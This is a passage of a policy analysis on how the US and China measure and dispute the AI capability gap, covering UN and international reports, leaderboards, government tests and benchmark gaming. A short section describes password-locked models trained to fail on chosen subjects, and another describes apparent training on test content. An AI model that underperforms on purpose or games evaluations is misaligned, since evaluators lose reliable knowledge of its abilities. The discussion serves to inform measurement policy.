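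According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers decide which comments to act on, so no government can remove a sentence it dislikes. Governments also don't have to stand by what the text says. According to the disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of its chair.

Thirty countries sat on the panel for the interim International AI Safety Report. The 2026 panel had 29, including China, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States backed the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed in February that it had declined to support the new edition.

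Americans did much of the work on the 2026 edition, although the US government did not take part. The writers include researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. China's government nominated a panel member, and two computer scientists from Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, but none of the 18 industry reviewers was a Chinese company.

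### Its comparisons between countries

The clearest comparison in the 2026 edition is a chart of "notable" AI models by country. In 2024, 64.5 percent of them came from the United States, 24.2 percent from China, and 12.3 percent from the rest of the world. (These add up to 101, so the last figure should probably be 11.3.) The numbers come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's definition of a notable model. They were more than a year old when the Safety Report came out.

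Bengio and colleagues use the chart to argue that a fault in one model could spread widely, because hospitals, banks and schools around the world depend on a few models, "mostly developed in the US and China". Their other remarks about countries are also incidental. They describe the United States as the place "where most frontier AI models are being developed" in a passage on electricity supply, and call Chinese developers "particularly important providers" in the chapter on open-weight models.

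That chapter also puts the best closed models "less than one year ahead" of the best open-weight ones, which is the closest the edition comes to measuring a gap. The caption of the accompanying chart gives the lag as "approximately one year", and both figures are based on Epoch AI's capability index. The edition gives no lag between China and the United States. A reader who treated open-weight models as Chinese and closed ones as American would conclude that China was about a year behind, but Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries found an average lag of seven months.

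Elsewhere the assessment does not rank countries. Its table of language systems lists 12 examples in almost alphabetical order, without scores. Five are Chinese and three are American.

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and they issued a "Key Update" to the 2025 edition partway through that year. The 2026 edition seems to have had no similar update by early December 2026, so its February comparisons are still the latest.

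### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 members. The United States requested a recorded vote on their appointment on 12 February 2026, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* by UNRIC, the UN's information service.

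Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the vote on the panel was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

UNRIC records an objection that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports a similar White House position, which is that transnational bodies should not set global standards that China and Russia could help shape. The panel can't set standards, since its job is to summarise research without recommending policies. The US probably voted no because it opposes a larger UN role in AI. The panel had no findings yet, so the US can't have been judging them, and China's vote in favour did not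 commit it to accepting them.

The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two members from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was the panel's first publication. It came out on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel can publish shorter thematic briefs in between.

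### What the preliminary report contains about countries

The panel found that American and Chinese companies develop "almost all leading general-purpose models". Using Stanford's 2026 AI Index, it also counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. China's share was therefore 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for 2024 in the Safety Report. Some of the increase could come from changes in what counts as notable, so China may be catching up more slowly than it appears from the two reports.

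*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, used Epoch AI data to count 164 "frontier" models released in 2025 and found the reverse order, with 79 Chinese models and 68 American. Oddly, this is more frontier models than notable ones for the same year, but neither term has a fixed definition. The panel could have put either country first, depending on which count it chose.

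Some of the panel's wording looks like the product of diplomacy. The panel names three companies that dominate steps in making AI chips, and places Nvidia "in the United States", ASML "in Europe" and TSMC "in East Asia". TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose status is the subject of the most dangerous dispute between the United States and China. The vagueness may not be deliberate, since the panel doesn't name ASML's home country, the Netherlands, either, but American and Chinese members could both sign a text that says "East Asia".

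Most of the panel's national comparisons are between the few countries that build AI and the many that don't. It also charts the best scores on three difficult tests, which shows how fast the frontier is moving but not which country's models set the records.

### How a sample became the "top 500"

The most quoted national figures in the preliminary report are the shares of computing power, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, for which the panel cites Pilz and colleagues. In the main text, the panel describes these as shares of the "500 largest-known private and public AI compute clusters" in 2025, but the sample had about 470 systems and dates from March of that year.

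In the executive summary, the panel left out the word "known" and wrote of "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". It called the estimates recent but gave no date, although they were 15 months old. UN News then repeated the summary's version among the key findings. Someone who read only the news story would assume that somebody had added up the 500 largest from a complete list of the world's AI supercomputers.

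The figures stayed the same throughout, but the warning that they came from a partial sample disappeared. The UN's name makes them look more certain without adding evidence.

### What the signatures are worth

Four scientists from the two rival countries put their names to a report that includes these shares. This formally commits them to very little, because the report is described in its disclaimer as a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Members do not represent any government, and nothing in the report suggests that Song, Wang, Kumar or Palmer checked the compute estimate themselves.

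It still matters that the figure stayed in the UN document, because it puts China far behind and comes from Western researchers whose Chinese data outsiders mostly can't check. If Chinese scientists considered it obviously wrong or propaganda, two of them had a chance to object. An official in Beijing who wants to use the figure can now cite a UN document that Chinese nationals helped write, which is easier to defend than citing Epoch AI.

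The figure was probably easier to accept because it appears in a passage about the dangers of concentrating AI in a few countries and companies. A Chinese reader can take it as a complaint about American dominance, and an American reader as a sign of success. A sentence stating how far behind China was would have been harder to agree on, even with the same data.

The American signatures carry less political weight than the Chinese ones, because China's government voted for the panel while the US government voted against appointing Kumar and Palmer, who then helped write the report. A US official can easily dismiss the report for that reason.

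### What line-by-line approval would change

The usual model for this kind of body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The authors attend these sessions and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them.

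This makes the summary much harder to disown, because a minister who disputes a finding has to explain why the country's own delegates approved it. Neither AI report creates that problem, so Beijing and Washington can ignore the 75 and 15 percent figures without contradicting anything they have agreed to.

Approval takes time, however. The IPCC finished its fifth round of assessments in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. The line-by-line sessions with governments aren't the only cause, since most of the writing and reviewing would take a long time even without governments. But even a process ten times as fast would take most of a year, and estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models can change by several months in that time.

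Approval also gives every government something close to a veto, and governments have used it on comparisons between countries. In 2014, delegates in Berlin removed charts showing greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income level from an IPCC summary. Some governments feared that the groupings would weaken their position in the coming climate negotiations. The charts remained in the full report, where far fewer people would see them. Governments could likewise block a sentence about how many months China trails the United States in AI, where more would be at stake.

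A government can leave an assessment body even after approving its findings. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. The American delegates' approval of earlier summaries still stands, but future summaries will not bind the United States in the same way.

The IPCC is also a poor guide to comparing countries because it was never the main source of such comparisons. Governments look up each other's emissions in the national inventories they file under the UN climate treaty, and the IPCC writes the methods for calculating them. For AI, one body could likewise assess the science while another collects national figures by agreed methods.

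### How much of the picture is shared

Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the launch of the UN report that the inequalities it describes were now "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". For the comparisons between the United States and China, "independently verified" is too strong. Neither group of writers measured anything about the two countries itself:

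| Comparison | Where it appears | Source of the data | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models: US 64.5%, China 24.2% | Safety Report, February 2026 | Stanford's AI Index, using Epoch AI's definition | 2024 |
| Open-weight models up to about a year behind closed ones | Safety Report, February 2026 | Epoch AI's capability index | 2025 |
| Notable models: US 59, China 35 | UN report, July 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | 2025 |
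| AI supercomputer performance: US 75%, China 15% | UN report, July 2026 | Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 |

The two reports don't provide much of a check on each other either. Bengio leads both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence. Nestor Maslej, first author of the AI Index behind the Safety Report's chart, is one of the Safety Report's core writers, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI is in its writing group. These ties give the writers a good understanding of the data, but if Epoch AI has miscounted China's models or computers, the mistake will probably appear in both reports.

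Annual reports have already gone out of date on matters unrelated to national rivalry. In February, the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5's score on FrontierMath as about 25 percent. It also reported that experts forecast a 50 percent chance that AI would reach 55 percent on the undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030. In July, the UN panel put the best score at 88 percent, on a set that includes research-level problems. An official still relying on the Safety Report in July would have been years behind on the state of the technology, at least in mathematics.

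The reports do better on matters that change slowly or that nobody disputes. Readers in both countries can learn from them that AI agents are taking on longer tasks, that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, and that two countries build almost all of the leading models. Chinese institutions have taken up this material readily. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised the Safety Report for an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai within three weeks of its release. The centre's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (CGAIG, 2026) covered the UN report in five days. Universities do not speak for the government, but an unwelcome document would get less attention than this.

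Agreement on such facts has not brought the two governments' policies closer. Governments had the UN report when they met in Geneva in July, yet Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. This isn't really a failure of the report, since governments can accept the same facts and still want different things.

The two reports show which two countries lead and roughly how they compare in computers and numbers of models, but neither estimates how far the best Chinese model is behind the best American one. A reader can't tell from them whether the gap is two months or twelve. The American and Chinese governments can run their own tests, but the UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The governments that would gain most from a neutral estimate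 are probably those outside the two leading countries that have to choose whose models to buy.

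## Which measurements China and the United States accept

Chinese newspapers and universities readily quote Western figures on the gap between Chinese and American AI, especially those from American universities and companies. American officials mostly quote their own government's tests. Both sides tend to choose numbers that support a policy they already want, but they also repeat some that make their own country look weaker.

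People can accept a figure to different degrees. A newspaper can quote it without checking it. An analyst can rely on it in an argument that would fail if the figure were wrong. A government can endorse it, which makes it awkward to disown later. People in both countries commonly quote and rely on figures, but neither government appears to have endorsed an outside estimate of how far apart the two countries' models are.

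### What Chinese newspapers quote

China Daily, a state newspaper, based its October 2026 article on the narrowing gap largely on Western data. The 3 percent estimate of the gap came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the model rankings from Artificial Analysis and the usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55.2 trillion. Usage depends on price as well as ability, and OpenRouter's figures exclude usage by customers who connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

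The newspaper also quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who said China was two to three months behind, down from two to three years before DeepSeek emerged. Epoch AI has measured no lag longer than 14 months since 2023, so Zhang's earlier figure makes China's progress look faster. Still, he said in a state newspaper that China was behind, and his estimate of the remaining gap is close to the shorter independent ones.

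The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, has published both favourable and unfavourable assessments of Chinese AI. On 22 July 2026, Chow wrote there that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Two days later, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a joint British and American finding that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a hacking test, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent. Alibaba also backs Moonshot AI, the model's developer, according to Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so the newspaper had a commercial reason to play the result down. However, it publishes in English from Hong Kong, so its coverage is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

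A state outlet can publish a measurement without endorsing it. The state broadcaster CGTN published *61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), which offers a different number as the measure of the real divide, but added a note that the article did not necessarily reflect its own views.

### How Chinese researchers use Stanford's figures

Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index goes well beyond quotation. The authors call the Index one of the most comprehensive publications in the field and use it as their main source. They correctly trace the 2.7 percent gap to votes on Arena, and they report large American leads in investment and notable models alongside it. (They count 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, as does Caixin Global. The UN panel gave higher counts, also citing Stanford.)

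The same paper warns of a "measurement crisis". Companies disclose less about their models, and their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Scores on a standard coding test have risen from about 60 percent to nearly 100, so the test is close to saturated. The paper concludes that a high ranking can't show how reliable a model is in real use. Yet it also lists as a "key fact" that the gap between the countries has essentially closed, based on a ranking.

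They seem less sceptical of this number than of others, but Stanford HAI does much the same. In its chapter on technical performance, it questions the reliability of benchmarks and then states that the gap between the two countries' models "has closed almost completely".

申 and 董 (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, rely more heavily on the 2.7 percent figure. They work at a Renmin University think tank, and their article first appeared in English in China Daily. They call the figure the "comprehensive performance gap", although Arena only records which of two answers people prefer. For hardware, they cite an Oxford study that found 26 major computing clusters in the United States and 22 in China. That count makes the countries look almost level, but chip-based estimates give the United States about seven times as much compute. They acknowledge that the United States makes more top models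 and attracts the best researchers.

They use near-parity to argue that the two countries should cooperate on AI risks and help developing countries. Near-parity suits this argument because a country far behind would have less to offer a partner. Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026) reports that China's president took a similar line at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that both countries had strong AI capabilities and more room for cooperation than competition. But "strong" does not commit China to a number, and a president could use the word whether the lag was three months or a year.

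### Measurements made in China

Chinese institutions also rank models themselves. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass. SuperCLUE focuses on Chinese-language tasks. All three have ranked both American and Chinese models. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, monitors frontier models from both countries for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

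Most American rankings include little testing in Chinese. China Daily quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as saying that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and could be better at Chinese-language tasks. Tests in Chinese would help a company choose a chatbot for customers in Shanghai, but they would be of little use to an American official worried about cyberattacks.

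A Chinese state institute was willing to publish a ranking of countries, the Global AI Innovation Index, that puts the United States first. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool also ranks the United States first, but with a lead more than twice as wide. The two indices use different data and weights, so the difference doesn't prove bias in either.

Some Chinese measurements have international partners. TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes a study by a Chinese data company and an office of the UN's industrial development agency. The study covers ten years of AI research and contains five rankings based on publications. The UN connection may make the study easier for other governments to cite, but publications are weak evidence of who has the best models.

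American officials would find some of the Chinese rankings awkward to adopt, whatever their quality. The United States put the Beijing Academy on its export blacklist in March 2025, so a US agency that used FlagEval would be relying on an organisation its own government had sanctioned.

### Washington as both competitor and examiner

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, where the international competition stands, and whether rivals' systems spread "malign foreign influence". It is also supposed to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it has a stake in the competition it measures.

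The conflict was clear in September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation also measured how often models repeated misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests supported the claim that DeepSeek was behind, but they included no models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so they couldn't show how far behind China was.

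Beijing could hardly endorse a measurement that includes a score for party propaganda. CAISI's more recent work may be less objectionable, since its key findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 covered only capabilities and safeguards. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and content manipulation.

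A more serious weakness is that political appointees can decide what CAISI publishes. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

In June 2026, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026). President Trump had just ordered three agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and had let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, and praised its public comparisons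 of Chinese and American models.

CAISI continued to publish reports on Chinese models. Its parent agency, NIST, lists reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the later GLM-5.3, and now abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI. But outsiders can't tell which results the government has held back. If it released only the tests on which Chinese models did badly, the overall picture would be misleading even if every published score were correct.

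CAISI's unstable management is another problem. Khanna notes that one head lost the job in April after four days and that the next resigned in July after three months.

The Just Security article proposes that the United States test Chinese models jointly with its allies, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from Britain's AISI, which had published only on American systems until 2026. British involvement probably makes the results more convincing in countries such as France or India. It is less likely to persuade Beijing, because the article also proposes using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models. A company that expects a bad score to shut it out of the American market has good reason to reject the test.

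### One result, several policies

Americans cited Kimi K3's launch in support of different policy arguments. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, collected reactions from the first day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the model showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when China was spending so much less.

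Khanna's letter used Kimi K3 to argue for more testing. It suggests that China may be only "3-6 months" behind, when CAISI's latest general estimate was six months. The letter quotes the joint assessment's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, but leaves out the assessment's first finding, that the model was well behind the best American models in hacking.

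*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, also uses a figure that makes China look strong. More than 100,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from any other family. Luong argues that wide use of Chinese models helps their developers improve them, which leads to still wider use.

American politicians often prefer figures that make China look strong, even though they are less flattering to the United States, because a threat helps them argue for money, new rules or fewer rules. Chinese writers more often want to show that China has caught up, so the same figures serve both purposes. For example, people in Beijing can cite a 2.7 percent gap to argue for cooperation, while people in Washington can cite it to argue for developing AI faster.

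The idea that each side accepts figures that support its policies fits the evidence better, but it is hard to disprove. If one ranking can support three unrelated policies in a day, nearly any use of a figure will seem to fit the idea. The best evidence against the idea would be people accepting figures that hurt their own case.

Organizations in both countries have reported results that don't favor their own side. CAISI (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and possibly harder to hijack than other Chinese models. Neither finding supports the US government's warnings to companies against using Chinese AI. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, it admitted that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Gizmodo. DeepSeek had made a similar admission about V4.

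Most of these admissions come from engineers, testers and companies, perhaps because others can easily check their claims. Customers can test a model within hours of its release, and a company that has overstated the model's abilities will look foolish. No such test exists for a minister's claim that American AI "dominates", because the word has no agreed meaning.

### A test that both sides use

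ExploitBench comes closest to a measurement that both countries already use. Carnegie Mellon University developed it and released it publicly. The American government's CAISI and Britain's AISI used it in July 2026 to show that Kimi K3 was behind. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai used it to promote GLM-5.3, reporting a score of 54.4 percent, more than double that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 were below 25 percent, which is consistent with Z.ai's claim.

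Z.ai's score was about 22 points below the average of the best American models in the July tests, assuming the test set-ups were similar. The headline about beating Western rivals relied on a different benchmark, CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent.

Japan then became the third government to evaluate the model. Its AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because the weights were public, a close American ally was able to confirm, in effect, a claim by the Chinese company Z.ai without having to trust it.

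This agreement covers only one narrow skill, attacking a single piece of browser software, and does not extend to mathematics or scientific research. Z.ai also had a good reason to adopt ExploitBench in August, because its score had just doubled. The agreement would be more impressive if Chinese developers kept reporting their scores after a bad result.

### What accepted measurements have in common

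| Measurement | Owner | Who uses it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's AI Index | American university | Fudan and Renmin researchers rely on it |
| 3 percent gap from Bloomberg Intelligence | American company | China Daily quotes it |
| Model counts on Hugging Face | American company | Luong relies on them |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | US government | Lutnick endorsed one, Budd and Khanna cite them, the South China Morning Post quotes one |
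| ExploitBench | American university | CAISI, AISI and Z.ai all run it |

China and the United States seem to accept measurements more readily when no government owns them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the private figures that Chinese writers use most also show the smallest gaps. Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent, for example, may appeal to them because it comes from a university or because the gap is small.

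Epoch AI's figures would help to separate these explanations, because Epoch AI is private and publishes most of its data but puts China seven months behind on average. If Chinese analysts used its estimates as often as Stanford's, a source's ownership would seem to matter more than whether its results flatter China. One case suggests this. The UN panel, which has two members from China, repeated the unflattering estimate of China's computing power by Pilz and colleagues, who drew on Epoch AI's data.

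That case also suggests that mixed authorship helps, though probably less when the authors come from two allied governments than from two rival ones. Fudan's analysts think China, the United States and Europe could realistically work together on the objective assessment of frontier models. They call it a "shared technical pain point" and expect it to be less sensitive than cross-border data or competition over technology.

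A newspaper can quote Bloomberg's 3 percent without seeing any of the scores behind it. Open data matters more when two sides disagree, because it lets them look for the cause. After CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score for V4 on a public science test, the dispute about V4 was over the choice of tests rather than anyone's honesty.

Reproducible tests on open-weight models have the best record so far, but they work much better for Chinese models than for American ones. A laboratory in Shanghai can download Kimi K3, run ExploitBench and check whether it scores 32 percent. It can't download the leading American models, which UK AISI and CAISI tested with their safeguards switched off. That was a sensible way to measure capability, but ordinary customers can't switch the safeguards off, so Chinese testers would have to take the American score on trust.

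## Gaming and strategic disclosure

So far, companies have had the most to gain from a flattering AI score, because they have products to sell. If the US and China tied export controls or a joint pause to an agreed figure, both governments would also have reasons to push it up or down. The figure might then stop measuring what it did before. This has already happened to some AI tests and to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking of countries.

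### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways this happens. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs no cheating. Suppose that

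measured score = true ability + luck

Choosing the model with the highest score favors luck as well as ability. If luck and ability vary equally across models, a model that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points above average in ability.

In the extremal case, a measure that works in its normal range fails at extreme values. For example, when models answer nearly every question correctly, many of the questions they still miss may have faulty answer keys, so a higher score could just mean that a model has learned the answer keys' errors.

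In the causal case, a government changes the measure without changing what it stands for. For years, Chinese local governments paid companies to file patents, and many of the resulting patents were worthless. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to end the payments by 2025. Patents are one of the statistics on which China leads the United States.

In the adversarial case, someone with different goals manipulates the measure, knowing that others will act on it. This is the main danger for a shared indicator, since rival governments have different goals almost by definition. Manheim and Garrabrant link it to Campbell's law, the principle that the more a social indicator matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

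The harm from gaming a measure depends on how wrong the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the danger is greatest when a measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Pushing such a measure up can be useless for the real goal, which the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which it calls the strong form.

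### Choosing tests and training on them

The easiest way to improve a score is to choose the test. This is partly why DeepSeek and CAISI differed by about six months on V4. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that leading models were within 30 points of each other on one coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, but 70 points apart on a newer one, DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70 percent and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 24 percent. A government could therefore make the gap look wide or narrow by choosing which test's real scores to quote.

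Developers can also train on the test itself, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect this in open-weight models. The researchers gave four Chinese base models (which have had only the first, general stage of training) a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in the original.

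The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first to last. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But it also misses leaked questions that were reworded, because it catches only exact copies.

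The same researchers found signs of the problem in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, has grading rules that are hidden from the agent. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included some of these rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts are approximate because another AI model made them. When the researchers used slightly changed versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 84 to 68 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76 to 63 percent.

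The changed tasks may be harder, and the researchers ran no American model for comparison. But Raschka's estimate that open-weight models are 93 days behind relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro's benchmark scores. If familiarity with the tests raised those scores, the real lag is longer.

Outsiders can run the word-for-word check only on models whose base weights are public. Because Chinese developers release base weights more often than American ones, they are more exposed to accusations of training on tests, whether or not they do so more often.

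### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the voting website on which Stanford's 2.7 percent gap is based. They combined public records with data they collected themselves, covering about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

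Researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers could see the scores and did not have to publish the bad ones. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that the version Meta submitted for ranking also differed substantially from the model it released.

If all the versions are equally good, the expected gain from picking the best of them is

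expected gain = (expected highest of K random draws) × (spread of the luck)

With 27 versions, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. The gain therefore depends on how noisy the scores are, and this became the main dispute. In the main text, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena, the website's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

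An independent estimate mostly supports LMArena. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calculates that picking the best of 27 versions would add 45 points to a model's rating in a sample with a median of 163 votes per model. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, the gain drops to 10 points. That is still a quarter of the 40-point American lead over China in March 2026, or more than a month of progress at the rate the top rating was rising.

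These estimates cover only luck, but voters can also have a real preference for one version of a model over another. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, well within the margin of error. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, though some of that 38-point difference may be luck too. Testing versions to find the one voters like best is a problem for a national indicator, because a developer can learn what voters like without making its model more capable. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is good, which is true for a chatbot company.

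Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena's data was unequal. Google received about 19 percent of it and OpenAI about 20 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard, which has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, is a poor guide to human votes. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but LMArena didn't dispute that companies test models privately.

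Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena updated in April 2026, says that a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the tested version until it can test the released one. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But companies may still test many versions and withdraw those that do badly, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted to ban. Votes cast after release remove most of the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version, but a model tuned to voters' tastes keeps its advantage.

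Small differences in rank mean little even without private testing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant.

People use such rankings even when they distrust them. All eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* consulted leaderboards despite doubting them. Busy officials would probably do the same.

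### Making a country look weaker

A low score is easier to produce than a high one. A developer can keep its best model private, or weaken a model before release, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Researchers have also trained models to fail at chosen subjects unless the prompt contains a password. If a country submitted such a model for testing, its low score would not show what the model can do.

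Testers can get a low score by making little effort. They can allow too few tokens, use a poor prompt or give the model bad tools. Readers usually can't tell, because Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, found that only 13 percent of the evaluation documents they examined said how much effort the testers had put into getting good results. (The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so that figure is rough.)

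Chips are harder to hide than models, but chips that a Chinese company rents abroad don't appear in China's total, whether analysts count by location or by owner. The company may only want to save money or get around export controls, but the effect on the statistics is the same as if it were hiding the chips deliberately.

### Why a state might want either

The classic reason to exaggerate is deterrence. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could say that when the country had only two or three. His father answered that the Americans had to believe it, because that would prevent an attack.

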